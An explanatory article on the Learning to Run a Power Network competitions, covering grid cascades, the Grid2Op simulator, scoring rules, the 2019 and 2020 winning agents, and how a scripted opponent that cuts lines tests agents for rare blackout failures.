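# Power-grid AI competitions and the testing of agents for rare failures

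## How a power grid fails and how the competitions simulate it

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which programs called agents operate a simulated electricity grid. RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage transmission network, started the series in 2019, and universities, research institutes and other grid operators joined as partners. Every five simulated minutes, an agent reads the state of the grid and decides whether to change anything. A test scenario usually lasts a simulated week (2,016 steps). The agent has to keep every customer supplied throughout, at low cost, and a blackout ends the scenario early. Many entrants train their agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Others write rules by hand or use a simulator to search through possible actions.

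*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) explains why a grid operator would want such agents. Wind and solar plants make flows harder to predict, while tight budgets and public opposition limit the construction of new lines, so operators have to run the existing network closer to its limits.

The competition series is also relevant to testing any agent whose worst failures are rare and severe. Blackouts across a whole city or country are rare, and a controller that handles fifty quiet weeks well may still fail to prevent a blackout in the fifty-first. In the second competition of 2020, the organisers added to the simulator a scripted *opponent* that disconnects power lines without warning. Understanding how the agents responded requires a little physics.

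### From one lost line to a blackout

Current heats a power line, and the heating grows with the square of the current. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags far enough, electricity jumps from it to the ground. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a white paper that introduces grids to machine-learning researchers, attributes the 2003 North American blackout to a flashover of this kind. Every line therefore has a thermal limit on its current. The *line loading* is the current divided by that limit, and a line is overloaded when its loading is above 1.

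Current divides among all available paths, with more flowing along those with lower resistance, so operators cannot choose the route it takes. When a line goes out of service, power stations still produce and customers still draw as much power as before, so the lost line's share shifts at once to neighbouring lines.

Suppose three parallel lines of equal resistance connect a group of power stations to a city that draws 2,400 amperes. Lines 1 and 2 have a limit of 1,000 amperes each, and line 3 has a limit of 1,500. (These illustrative figures ignore losses and voltage changes.) Lightning then knocks out line 1.

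| Stage | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 800 A, loading 0.80 | 800 A, loading 0.80 | 800 A, loading 0.53 |
| Line 1 lost | out | 1,200 A, loading 1.20 | 1,200 A, loading 0.80 |
| Line 2 trips | out | out | 2,400 A, loading 1.60 |
| Line 3 trips | out | out | out: the city is dark |

After the lightning strike, lines 2 and 3 can together carry 2,500 amperes, which is more than the city needs. They still fail, because lines of equal resistance share the current equally, even when one has more spare capacity. A chain of disconnections like this, in which the loss of each line overloads others, is called a *cascade*.

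An operator or agent has only the minutes between an overload and the resulting trip to respond. Grid2Op, the open-source simulator used in every edition since 2020, models this delay with a counter. Under the defaults on its *Parameters* page, a line may stay above its limit for two steps and trips if the overload lasts longer. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021), which describes the winning agent of late 2020, puts the allowed time at 15 minutes, after which the line stays out for at least an hour. Grid2Op's default code also immediately trips any line above twice its limit. Under these rules, the city in the example loses power about half an hour after the lightning.

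### N-1 and the operator's remedies

To guard against cascades, operators follow the *N-1* rule, which requires the grid to stay secure after any *contingency*, the loss of a single component. The three-line corridor satisfies N-1 only while the city draws less than 2,000 amperes, because any two surviving lines share the current equally and at least one of them has a limit of 1,000. With all three lines working, the corridor could carry 3,000. The rule therefore keeps a third of the capacity in reserve for an event that may not happen all year.

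Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* page describes a strict and a weaker version of the rule. Under the strict version, no line exceeds its limit after the contingency, even if nobody reacts. The weaker version allows an overload as long as some quick corrective action removes it. Under either version, a grid can pass the check at every separate moment and still fail over the whole outage, because a battery might relieve a line for one step and run empty before the lost line returns.

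Kelly and colleagues rank the corrective actions by cost. The cheapest is switching a line in or out of service, followed by regrouping the connections inside a substation. Both are *topology actions*, which reroute power over existing equipment and cost almost nothing. *Redispatch*, or changing the output of power plants, costs more because the operator may need expensive generation. Disconnecting customers ranks last, and it is not a remedy in L2RPN, where a run ends as soon as any customer loses supply.

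A substation in the competitions has two busbars, metal bars to which lines, power plants and customers connect. When everything is connected to one bar, the substation is a single junction. An agent can regroup the connections by moving some of them to the second bar. This splits the substation into two junctions with no direct link between them and changes the flows across the surrounding grid.

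Just after the corridor loses line 1, the other two lines carry 1,200 amperes each. An agent could then split the city's substation so that line 2 feeds districts drawing 950 amperes and line 3 feeds the remaining 1,450. This would bring both lines under their limits, at loadings of 0.95 and 0.97, without changing any power plant's output. But each part of the city would then depend on a single line, and losing either line would immediately black out customers. An agent that judges actions only by present loadings would have no reason to avoid this split.

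If lightning had struck line 3, no split would have been enough, because lines 1 and 2 can carry only 2,000 amperes together. The agent would have needed redispatch, in which plants on the city's side of the corridor raise their output and the distant ones lower theirs. A shift equivalent to 500 amperes would reduce the current on each line to 950 amperes. But plants can change output only so fast, and the shift would have to happen before the lines trip after 15 minutes.

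The cheap topology actions are also numerous. The six connections of a substation can be assigned to two busbars in 64 ways, or 32 if mirror images are counted once. Marot and colleagues counted 2^56 busbar configurations on the 14-substation grid of 2019. The 118-substation grid of late 2020 offered more than 70,000 distinct topology actions at a single step, far too many to try one by one in real time.

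### One step in Grid2Op

The documentation of Grid2Op breaks each five-minute step into a fixed sequence, which comes down to this:

1. The agent receives an observation: the flow on every line, production and consumption across the grid, the present topology, and how long each piece of equipment must still wait before it can change again. Planned maintenance appears in advance. Faults and attacks, which Grid2Op's tutorial contrasts with maintenance on this point, do not.
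2. The agent chooses an action, which may be to do nothing. By default it may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step. Competitions add a *cooldown*, a waiting time before the agent can touch the same equipment again; in the 2021 edition, as *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes it, this was 15 minutes. Redispatch has to respect the speed at which each plant can change its output.
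3. The simulator loads the next values of production and consumption, applies the agent's action together with any maintenance or attack, and runs a power-flow calculation, which finds the voltages and currents that satisfy the physical laws across the whole grid. If the equations have no solution, the run ends.
4. The simulator disconnects any line that has exceeded its limit for too long or by too much. It then repeats the power-flow calculation without that line and checks again, until no further line trips. Several stages of a cascade can therefore play out inside one five-minute step.
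5. The simulator updates the overload counters and cooldowns and passes the agent a new observation.

Real operators also have to keep voltage within a range and production equal to consumption. In L2RPN the simulator handles both, so the agent deals almost entirely with overloaded lines.

An agent can test an action before taking it by using Grid2Op's *simulate* function, which applies the action to a forecast of the next step and returns the predicted state of the grid. In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) reviewed the entries to the late-2020 competition and found that all of the top ten teams in both tracks used *simulate*. Commonly, a neural network proposes a short list of actions, and the agent tests each one with *simulate* and takes the one that leaves the lowest loading on the most heavily loaded line.

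The forecast of demand and wind can be wrong, but its omission of future attacks and faults matters more here. An action that looks safe in *simulate* is safe provided nothing breaks. For the split substation above, the function would return loadings of 0.95 and 0.97 without showing that the city had lost its backup.

An agent can fill this gap by testing outages of its own choosing. Example code in Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* guide tests each candidate action against a list of line losses, one at a time, and picks the action that withstands the most of them. This amounts to an N-1 check for the next few minutes. Testing 20 candidate actions against 186 possible line losses takes 3,720 power-flow calculations for a single decision, and the late-2020 rules capped an agent's running time on the evaluation platform at 30 minutes. The example uses Grid2Op's *Simulator* class, which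 never trips an overloaded line, so it shows the first overload after an outage but not any cascade that follows.

### Why a test has to create its own outages

The simplest agent in the competitions never acts. The organisers use this *do-nothing agent* as a baseline, and since 2020 an agent that matches its result has scored zero. In 2019 Marot and colleagues found that it kept the grid safe most of the time and did much better than an agent that acted at random. Strong agents also do nothing on quiet days. In their survey of the field, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) report that one of the 2019 winners introduced an *activation threshold*, a line loading below which the agent leaves the grid alone, and that all the later competition entries they reviewed adopted one.

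Contingencies and the overloads that follow them are rare, as Marot and colleagues noted in the paper on the first competition, and the late-2020 test gave each agent only 24 simulated weeks. If outages had occurred at their natural frequency, most agents would have met few or no dangerous ones, and the ranking would have reflected how they managed ordinary peaks in demand rather than dangerous outages.

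One could instead test an agent against every possible outage. On a grid with 186 lines, a single outage could begin in about 375,000 ways during one week (186 lines times 2,016 steps), and each would need its own run because the agent's reaction changes what happens next. Grid2Op's developers present the opponent as a substitute for testing every outage. Their ideal opponent would always cut the line whose loss is worst for the agent being tested, so an agent that survived that attack could survive any other. They concede that such an opponent is very hard to find, so they used rules of thumb to choose which lines to cut.

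Those rules affect the score. Suppose an agent loses the grid in one of every twenty contingencies, a *conditional failure rate* of 5 percent. With one attack a week, it completes 95 percent of its weeks. With one attack a day, it completes about 70 percent (0.95 to the seventh power, if the attacks are independent). The same agent scores lower in the second test because its *exposure*, the number of contingencies it meets, is higher.

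The choice of lines can matter just as much. An agent that cannot survive the loss of one particular line may get a perfect result if the opponent never cuts that line. The zero of the scale also changes, because the do-nothing agent's result depends on the outages in the test. Fifty points in one edition may therefore not represent the same skill as fifty in another. A real grid's operator would want to know how often an agent would cause or allow a blackout when outages occur at their natural rate on all the lines, and no competition score gives that number directly.

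### The editions from 2019 to 2026

The editions up to 2022 were named after the academic conferences that hosted them (IJCNN, WCCI, NeurIPS and ICAPS). L2RPN's *Competitions* page gives their dates and aims, and Grid2Op's *Available environments* page gives the grid size for each edition from 2020 to 2022 and for one of the two in 2023. All the grids derive from standard IEEE test networks, and the 36-substation grid is part of the 118-substation one. The 2022 version of the larger grid has 186 lines, 91 points of consumption and 62 generators, according to the Grid2Op page.

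The sources differ on which actions the first edition, in 2020, allowed. Van der Sar and colleagues describe it as restricted to topology actions, but Grid2Op's list includes redispatch, which Kelly and colleagues had announced for that year. The table follows Grid2Op. The survey treats the 2023 Delft competition, which ran from June to November according to L2RPN's contest page, as a repeat of the 2022 task. The 2026 competition is part of the research project AI4REALNET, which planned it alongside contests on railways and air traffic, according to the project's *AI Competitions* page. The dashes in its row mark details given in the section on that challenge.

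| Edition | Substations | Did an opponent cut lines? | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, IJCNN | 14 | No | First edition; topology actions only, on an earlier simulator called pypownet |
| 2020, WCCI | 36 | No | Grid2Op, planned maintenance, redispatch |
| 2020, NeurIPS, robustness track | 36 | Yes | The opponent |
| 2020, NeurIPS, adaptability track | 118 | No | Full-size grid; shares of renewable energy that agents had not met in training |
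| 2021, ICAPS | 36 | Yes | Alarms to a human operator before a failure |
| 2022, WCCI | 118 | Yes | Batteries; an energy mix with less than 3 percent fossil fuel |
| 2023, Île-de-France | 118 | Yes | Alerts about dangerous line losses |
| 2023, Delft | 118 | Yes | Repeat of the 2022 task |
| 2026, AI4REALNET | — | — | Power-grid contest in a set of three, again on Grid2Op |

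## The 2019 competition, which had no outages

The first competition opened in May 2019 and ran for six weeks. A hundred people signed up, and about fifteen submitted agents regularly. The agents had to run a grid of 14 substations and 20 lines using topology actions alone. Lines could trip only after an overload, because the organisers left out contingencies and planned maintenance.

Marot and colleagues explain that on so small a grid, outages would usually make a scenario impossible to finish. Only two corridors, one in the west and one in the east, connect the transmission network in the south to the distribution network in the north. An agent can relieve an overloaded corridor by shifting some of its power to the other, but no topology action helps when both are overloaded. The organisers therefore chose thermal limits that kept the congestion mainly in the western corridor. An outage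 in the eastern corridor at a busy hour could have cut off the only alternative route.

With no outages, the overloads all came from peaks in consumption and production. The scenarios covered winter months, and overloads clustered on weekday evenings and around noon. Under the do-nothing agent, the western lines were overloaded about 3 percent of the time. To check that the task was feasible, the organisers ran simple agents that each kept the grid in one fixed topology picked by experts. Between them, these agents resolved 85 percent of the overloads.

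Removing these events was reasonable for a contest, since every entrant scores zero on a scenario that nobody can finish. But it makes the results a poor estimate of risk, because the N-1 rule exists to protect against those events. Van der Sar and colleagues call such rules an N-0 setting, in which an agent need not prepare for the loss of any component. An agent could have operated the three-line corridor described earlier throughout the 2019 competition without penalty, even though losing a single line could black out the city.

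### A score that mostly measured survival

The score rewarded spare capacity. Each line's margin at a given step was

margin = max(0, 1 − line loading),

and the line earned f(margin) points, with f(x) = 1 − (1 − x)². For a line below its limit, this works out to 1 minus the square of the loading. The organisers wanted relief on a busy line to count for more than relief on an idle one, and the curve does this: lowering a loading from 0.9 to 0.8 earns 0.17 points, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 earns 0.05. The simulator added up the points over all lines and all steps. An illegal action earned zero for its step.

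An agent that caused a blackout scored zero for the entire scenario, losing any points it had already earned. A blackout in the last five minutes of the third day led to the same score as one in the first hour.

*AI-Based Autonomous Line Flow Control via Topology Adjustment for Maximizing Time-Series ATCs* (Lan, Duan and colleagues, 2019) includes figures that show how much this rule mattered. The researchers belonged to the winning team, Geirina, from the research institute GEIRI North America. They tested versions of their agent on 200 one-day scenarios not used in training. The "early warning" in the table is a check that the agent runs before acting.

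| Agent | Blackouts in 200 days | Mean score, all days | Mean score, completed days only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 91 | 2,471 | 4,535 |
| Trained, no early warning | 7 | 4,270 | 4,424 |
| Trained, early warning at loading 0.85 | 0 | 4,253 | 4,253 |
| Trained, early warning at loading 0.925 | 0 | 4,493 | 4,493 |

The do-nothing agent has the highest score in the table on completed days alone, partly because it completed only the 109 easier days. But the margins of the agents that survived hardly differ. The two early-warning versions are less than 6 percent apart, whereas a single blackout in ten scenarios of equal length reduces the total score by about 10 percent. An entrant could seldom make up for a blackout by running the grid more efficiently the rest of the time.

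The formula also gave learning agents poor feedback. Because the margin cannot fall below zero, a line scores zero whether its loading is 1.05 or 1.60. An agent that brings a line down from 1.60 to 1.05 has removed most of the overload that threatens the grid, but the line's score stays at zero. The overloaded line therefore gives the agent no signal in the states that lead to a cascade. The agent does get a zero later if the grid blacks out, but that zero does not identify which of several hundred earlier actions caused the blackout.

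The second-place team, Learning_RL, had a similar problem with the simulator's default reward, which was +1 for every step survived and −1 for a blackout. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues, 2021) reports that after 5,000 training runs the team's agent still could not keep the grid running for more than 50 steps, or about four hours. The team wrote a new reward that turns negative once a line passes 95 percent of its limit and keeps falling as the overload grows. At the strictest setting, the penalty is 6.5 points for a line at 160 percent of its limit and 1 point at 105 percent, so the agent gains by reducing an overload even before eliminating it. The penalty for a blackout is 100 points.

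### The final test and the two winning agents

For the final ranking, the organisers ran each agent on ten secret scenarios lasting one to three days, with a 20-minute limit on computing time. They did not draw the ten at random. According to the lead organiser's slides, *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world* (Marot, 2020), the do-nothing agent could finish two of them. It failed on six more, but at least one of the organisers' other baselines succeeded on each. All the expert baselines had failed on the last two.

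Three entries, two from Geirina and one from Learning_RL, finished all ten scenarios. Three other leading entries each failed to finish one scenario. Two of these had finished every scenario in the validation phase, when entrants could still see their results and revise their agents. Even within the competition, finishing every scenario in one small set did not guarantee doing so in the next.

The two winning teams used quite different methods. Learning_RL used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which trains two neural networks together. The actor proposes an action, and the critic estimates the future reward from the grid's current state. When the outcome is better than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to repeat the action. The team removed mirror-image busbar actions, which cut the number of substation actions from 312 to 156, and then used *curriculum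 learning*, training the agent in three stages of rising difficulty. In the first stage, overloaded lines never tripped, so the agent could make mistakes and still see what followed. In the second, a line tripped only after carrying more than twice its limit for a long time. The third stage applied the competition's real rules.

In the competition, this agent took the action its network ranked highest. It was the only entry that never called the simulator's forecast before acting, and van der Sar and colleagues found no later competition solution that did the same. Skipping the forecast made it the fastest entry. The agent ended up acting at only two substations, which Marot and colleagues considered somewhat restrictive.

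Geirina used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run value of every available action. Its variant, a "dueling" network, estimates the value of the grid's state separately from the advantage of each action. The team cut the action list from 3,120 to 251 and first trained the network to imitate values that a simulator had computed for 40,000 grid states. After imitation alone, the agent failed to keep the grid running on 198 of the 200 test days. Further training, in which the agent simulated its ten most promising actions at each step and took the best, reduced the failures to seven.

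The early-warning check then removed nearly all the remaining failures. It combined the activation threshold that later entries adopted with a simulated comparison of the actions that the network rated highest. Lan and colleagues give the submitted version's threshold as 0.885, although the organisers' paper gives it as 80 percent. With the check, the agent failed on none, one or two of the 200 days, depending on the threshold. The check changes both when the agent acts and how it chooses an action, and the published tests do not separate the effects of these two changes.

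Simulating actions before taking them did not guarantee safety. Smart Dispatcher, an expert system built on rules from grid operation, also relied on simulation and was among the entries that lost a scenario. In the run that the organisers examined, it kept switching back and forth when the grid was heavily loaded, and they suspected that its own actions were causing some of the overloads. Each of these actions can look safe in a forecast one step ahead, even if the sequence leads to an overload later.

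### The best possible play, found with hindsight

A survival count gives no indication of how well an agent used the grid between emergencies. To measure this, the organisers computed an *oracle*, a nearly optimal course of action worked out after the fact, with full knowledge of how production and consumption would develop. Marot and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. They picked a small set of useful actions: 13 busbar configurations at five substations, plus the switching of four lines.
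2. They combined these into several thousand complete topologies.
3. They ran every test scenario under each topology separately, held fixed from start to finish, and recorded the score at every step.
4. They linked the topologies into a graph, with a connection wherever the rules allowed an agent to move from one to another in the next step.
5. They searched the graph for the path with the highest total score.

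The best path does not always include the best topology at a given moment, because the rules may not allow a direct move to it. No real agent could follow such a path, since it depends on knowing the future. The path is only an approximate upper limit on performance, because the search covered a small part of all possible topologies, but it beat every entry.

Geirina's agent averaged about 72 over the ten scenarios, ranging from 47 to 93, on a scale where 0 represents the do-nothing agent's margins and 100 the oracle's. Smart Dispatcher averaged about 43 and scored below zero in one scenario. The oracle changed the grid every two or three steps, while the learning agents mostly left it alone. Marot and colleagues' explanation is that one blackout was enough to lose the competition, so entrants worked on avoiding blackouts and paid little attention to margins.

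Like the competition, the oracle does not account for outages. It optimises spare capacity on an intact grid, so a topology that scores 100 on this scale may still fail the N-1 test.

### What longer runs uncovered

After the competition, the organisers ran three of the agents again on a larger batch of month-long scenarios from the public training data. All three had several outages.

| Agent | Simulates before acting? | Blackouts in the ten test scenarios | Failures in the monthly rerun |
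|---|---|---|---|
| Geirina (deep Q-learning) | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Learning_RL (A3C) | No | 0 | 11 |
| Smart Dispatcher (expert system) | Yes | 1 | 9 |

All three failed scenario 37. The A3C agent ranked above the expert system in the final test but below it in the rerun, though a difference of two failures could easily be due to chance.

Marot and colleagues do not state how many scenarios the batch contained, so these counts do not give failure rates. Geirina's agent failed in 0.5 percent of scenarios if the rerun used all 1,000 of the 28-day scenarios in the public data set, but in 10 percent if it used 50, the number in the organisers' separate count of overloads.

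Failure rates can be calculated from the teams' own tests. Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues ran their A3C agent on 150 separate weeks, letting it act only when some line was above 80 percent of its limit, and it completed 120. An agent that fails in one week out of five is far from safe. But the ten secret scenarios totaled only 10 to 30 days, and if failures occurred at a steady rate, such an agent would get through 20 days without a blackout slightly more than half the time. The secret scenarios were harder than average, which lowers those odds, but a result with no blackouts was still not very surprising.

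Geirina's results show the same effect at a lower failure rate. Lan and colleagues report that their agent performed badly in 12 of 200 longer scenarios, each lasting 18 days, which is about one bad outcome per 300 simulated days. At that rate, fewer than one failure would be expected in 200 single days, which is consistent with the zero to two the team saw. A final test of at most 30 days would have revealed the problem about one time in ten, and ten clean runs set only a loose upper limit on the true failure rate.

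Marot and colleagues interpreted the failures in the rerun as a sign of instability over long periods. They had noticed that the topology under Geirina's agent drifted further and further from its starting configuration, which might be harmless over three days but quite harmful over thirty. The agent may also have failed simply because a month contains many more congested weekday evenings than a two-day scenario. The timing of the failures would help distinguish these explanations, because drift should cause more failures late in the month, but the paper gives only the totals.

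The organisers concluded that they needed to revise how they selected scenarios and build a more comprehensive benchmark. Longer scenarios would have exposed more of the failures in 2019 but would still not have shown how any of these agents coped with a sudden outage. Even in the monthly rerun, lines went out of service only when the agents switched them off or allowed them to overload.

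## The 2020 robustness track, where an opponent cut power lines

RTE and its partners ran two competitions in 2020. The earlier one, linked to the WCCI conference, added planned maintenance but no sudden outages, and the winning agent, built by a team from the Korean university KAIST, took advantage of that. When a line became overloaded, the agent switched it off before the simulator could trip it, which avoided the wait of at least an hour that follows a trip. Marot showed this in slides from July 2020 and called the strategy "smart but risky". It works only if no neighbouring line fails while carrying the extra current.

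The later competition ran from July to October for the NeurIPS conference and had two tracks. In the robustness track, agents ran a grid of 36 substations and 59 lines, and an opponent cut lines without warning. According to Marot and colleagues, the opponent was the only difference from the WCCI task.

### How the opponent chose its targets

Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe an opponent that follows fixed rules and does not adapt to the agent it faces. It could cut only ten of the 59 lines. The maintenance schedule took the same ten out of service from time to time, so agents had already met the loss of each line in training, and the organisers hoped this would keep the task from becoming too hard. For each simulated day, the opponent does the following:

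1. It draws a time at random from the day's 288 steps, all equally likely.
2. At that time, it sets aside any of the ten lines that are already out of service.
3. It divides the loading of each remaining line by a fixed number, roughly that line's own average loading.
4. It picks one line at random, with a probability proportional to the result of step 3.
5. It disconnects the line for four hours (48 steps), during which the agent cannot reconnect it.

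When the four hours are over, the line stays out until the agent reconnects it.

Marot and colleagues write that the opponent disconnected "one of the most loaded lines", but Omnes and colleagues describe a different rule, which matches Grid2Op's code. Any of the ten lines can be hit, and a line's chance rises when it carries more than it usually does. Each line's weight is its current load divided by its average load, both measured as fractions of the line's limit. The averages in Grid2Op's published settings range from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose a line with an average of 0.6 is now at 0.90, a line with an average of 0.2 is at 0.40, and the other eight are at their averages. The weights are 1.5, 2 and 1 for each of the other eight, which add up to 11.5. The line at 0.90 has a 13 percent chance of being hit and the line at 0.40 has a 17 percent chance, although the first is much closer to its limit.

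An attack was also as likely at three in the morning as at the evening peak, because its timing does not depend on demand. If the loading of every line doubles in the evening, all the weights double and the probabilities stay the same. Many attacks therefore came when the grid had plenty of spare capacity. Grid2Op's timing code also prevents attacks from overlapping, though one can come late on Monday and the next early on Tuesday.

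Omnes and colleagues were aiming for a compromise. They wanted attacks to be dangerous, but also spread evenly over the lines, because they considered an even spread more realistic and harder for entrants to predict. They wrote the two aims as a single quantity for the opponent to minimise,

E[ΣR + μδ],

where ΣR is the agent's total reward, δ is the largest difference between the numbers of attacks on any two lines, and μ sets how much evenness counts. The weighted random draw is a hand-made approximation to the solution. They did not train an opponent to find a better one, because that would have required a supply of reliable and varied agents to train it against.

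The organisers disclosed the opponent to entrants in the rules on CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020) page and announced that the final test would use the same one. Entrants could therefore train on the same ten outages that the test contained, so a high score is no evidence of how an agent would handle the loss of any of the other 49 lines.

With one attack a day, the 24 test weeks included about 168 scheduled attacks, or 17 per line. An agent whose grid blacked out missed the rest of that week's attacks, so weaker agents faced fewer *realized attacks*, the disconnections that the opponent carried out. The random choice of line also depended on line loadings, which the agent's actions changed, so two agents could face different attacks in the same week.

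### What the points measured

The organisers replaced the 2019 score with one based on money. While the grid is running, each step costs the price of the energy lost as heat in the lines, plus twice the market price of any redispatched energy. After a blackout, every remaining step of the week costs the price of all the electricity that customers would have used, which is far more. A conversion along straight lines then turns the week's total cost into points:

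| Points | Reference case |
|---|---|
| −100 | Blackout at the very start |
| 0 | The do-nothing agent |
| 80 | The whole week completed, with energy losses at an ordinary level |
| 100 | The whole week completed, with losses 20 percent lower |

The final score was the average over 24 weeks, two from each month of the year. The organisers hand-picked them to vary in difficulty.

Because a blackout costs so much more than normal operation, the points depend almost entirely on how long the agent lasts. If consumption is constant and operating costs are small enough to ignore, an agent that lasts n steps of a 2,016-step week, in which the do-nothing agent lasts d steps, scores

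- −100 × (1 − n/d) if n is less than d,
- 80 × (n − d)/(2,016 − d) otherwise.

Suppose the do-nothing agent lasts 50 steps, a little over four hours.

| The agent lasts | Points |
|---|---|
| 40 steps | −20 |
| 50 steps | 0 |
| 60 steps | 0.4 |
| 1,728 steps (six days) | 68 |
| 2,016 steps (the full week) | 80 |

An agent that fails 50 minutes before the do-nothing agent loses 20 points, while one that lasts 50 minutes longer gains less than half a point, because the scale assigns 100 points to the first 50 steps and 80 to the other 1,966. Marot and colleagues acknowledged that the scale was too harsh around zero, where agents lost up to 20 points over a few steps. A 20-point loss in one week lowers the average over 24 weeks by 0.8 points, which is more than half the gap between third and fourth place.

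The fourth row is a bigger problem for anyone interested in rare failures. An agent that blacked out the grid at the end of the sixth day of every week would average 68 points under these assumptions, which is more than the winner got. An agent that completed 15 of the 24 weeks and did no better than the do-nothing agent in the other nine would average 50. The 2019 rule, which gave zero for any scenario with a blackout, would have reversed their ranking. Partial credit makes sense for a contest because it lets entrants see whether they are making progress, but nobody can work out the number of blackouts from the score.

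The scale also changes in weeks that the do-nothing agent survives. Matching that agent's operating cost earns zero, and only a lower cost earns more. In *0 Score Issue*, a forum thread from a practice competition, djmax008 (2020) was puzzled that their agent had completed a scenario without a blackout but scored −0.0. An organiser replied that this was not a bug. If the do-nothing agent survived two of the 24 weeks, an agent that never had a blackout but saved no money would average 73 points instead of 80.

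A score of zero was a low baseline because the do-nothing agent does not reconnect lines after an attack. An agent that only reconnects lines scored 10.76 when Omnes and colleagues tested it against the opponent.

No team earned any of the 20 points for cheaper operation, and Marot and colleagues wondered whether the task was too complex or the incentive too weak. The scoring code may also have contributed. The version that Grid2Op publishes mistakenly subtracts consumption from itself instead of from production, so it calculates losses as zero. As a result, an agent would have to operate for free to reach 100, and cutting losses by 20 percent earns about 4 points instead of 20. It is unclear whether the 2020 evaluation server ran the same line of code.

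### How the leading agents worked

Sixty-four teams appeared on the leaderboard, and about 15 participants in the robustness track scored above 25, roughly the level of the organisers' own expert system. These were the top five:

| Entry | Team | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agent | Baidu | 59.26 | Neural network trained by evolutionary search |
| binbinchen | Huawei, with Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities | 46.89 | Imitation of an expert system, then reinforcement learning |
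| lujixiang | NARI, a Chinese power-equipment company | 44.62 | Deep Q-learning |
| djmax008 | Geirina, the 2019 winner | 43.16 | Reinforcement learning with a graph neural network |
| tlEEmCES | A German team | 41.38 | Expert system |

Besides using an activation threshold and *simulate*, the top agents reconnected lost lines as soon as the rules allowed and tried to return to the original topology when they could. The grid had 66,918 possible topology actions, and every top-ten team cut its list to 1,000 or fewer. They had little choice, because the limit of 30 minutes for 24 weeks allowed only about 37 milliseconds per step. An agent had time for a long search only if it didn't search on quiet steps. Nine of the top ten also used redispatch, which Marot and colleagues thought was probably necessary in the hardest weeks despite its cost.

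Baidu's researchers had no background in power systems. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* describes their agent, which, like many others, combines a neural network with *simulate*. The network gives each action in its list a probability, and the agent simulates the 100 most probable ones and discards any that break the rules.

Choosing actions by simulation creates a difficulty for training. Ordinary methods work out how a small change in each of the network's parameters would change the result, but they cannot trace that effect through a simulator that simply returns an answer. The team therefore used *evolution strategies*, which need only the final result of a run:

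1. Make many copies of the network and add a different random noise vector ε to the parameters θ of each.
2. Let each copy operate the grid for a whole run, and record its total reward r. According to Marot and colleagues, the reward was simply how long the agent survived.
3. Move the original parameters towards the noise that did well: θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) × Σ rε, where n is the number of copies, σ is the size of the noise and α is the size of the step.
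4. Repeat.

Training the agent took about a hundred rounds, each of which used 10,000 runs and lasted about an hour on 500 processors. Marot and colleagues give a training time of 30 minutes, which may refer to something smaller. The leading teams had been stuck at about 45 points since the middle of the competition. In the last week or so, Baidu submitted agents trained this way and gained about 10 points.

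A plausible reason is that *simulate* leaves out future attacks, whereas the reward in step 2 covers the entire run, including attacks hours after an action. The network can therefore learn to propose actions that hold up when a line is lost later. In the team's experiments, a network trained with a larger set of candidates performed better even when every network got the same 100 candidates in the test, so the training had improved the proposals themselves. The training also took about a million runs with an attack every day. The agent had therefore met each of the ten outages many thousands of times before the test, which isn't possible for outages missing from the simulator.

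Huawei's team first built an expert agent that chose from 200 actions and scored between 40 and 45. A network trained to imitate it scored 40. The team then improved the network with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that keeps each update small. This raised its score to nearly 50, roughly 10 points more than before but only 5 to 10 more than the expert agent. NARI's method closely resembled the one Geirina had used to win in 2019.

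The fifth-placed expert system was only about 3 points behind NARI. It tried an ordered list of promising topology actions in the simulator and calculated redispatch separately. Marot and colleagues concluded from such results that there is a limit to what machine learning adds to these tasks. That seems right for most of the field, but it is harder to reconcile with Baidu's 18-point lead over the expert system.

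The three leading agents intervened rarely. Over all the test weeks, Baidu's agent reconfigured substations 299 times, or about a dozen times per week, NARI's 296 times and Huawei's 173 times. In more than 70 percent of interventions, the agent made a single reconfiguration and then went back to doing nothing. NARI's agent sometimes made up to 15 reconfigurations in a row, while Baidu's never made more than six. Each of the three acted at between 16 and 20 different substations, compared with only two for the 2019 runner-up.

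### Nine weeks that nobody finished

In nine of the 24 weeks, every agent failed to keep the grid running to the end of the week. Seven of those weeks fell between November and March, when higher consumption loads the lines more heavily.

Baidu's winning agent averaged 59.26 points over 24 weeks, or about 1,422 in total. It can have completed at most 15 of those weeks, so it lost the grid in at least nine. Fifteen completed weeks would have earned 1,200 points, at 80 each, so at least 222 of its points, about 15 percent, must have come from weeks that ended in a blackout.

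That is not an estimate of how often the agent would fail on a real grid, since the organisers picked difficult weeks and cut a line every day. It also doesn't show how often the agent failed when attacked, because some blackouts may have come from high demand alone, and Marot and colleagues do not separate these from blackouts caused by attacks. If all nine blackouts followed an attack, the agent failed in at least 5 percent of the attacks it met (9 out of at most about 168).

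Some of the nine weeks may have been impossible. Marot and colleagues examined the state of the grid when the agents failed and sorted the weeks into groups:

| What it would have taken to survive | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Topology actions alone | 4 |
| Topology actions combined with redispatch | 3 |
| Remedies missing from the competition, such as voltage control or disconnecting some customers | 2 |

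An impossible week lowers every agent's score and doesn't help show which agent is better. The organisers made feasibility a design criterion but had no reliable way to check it. If an agent completes a week, the week was possible, at least with the attacks that agent met. If every agent fails, the week may be impossible or the agents may not be good enough. Nobody can search all the alternatives, because there are tens of thousands of actions at every step. Marot and colleagues accept that they can often judge feasibility only afterwards.

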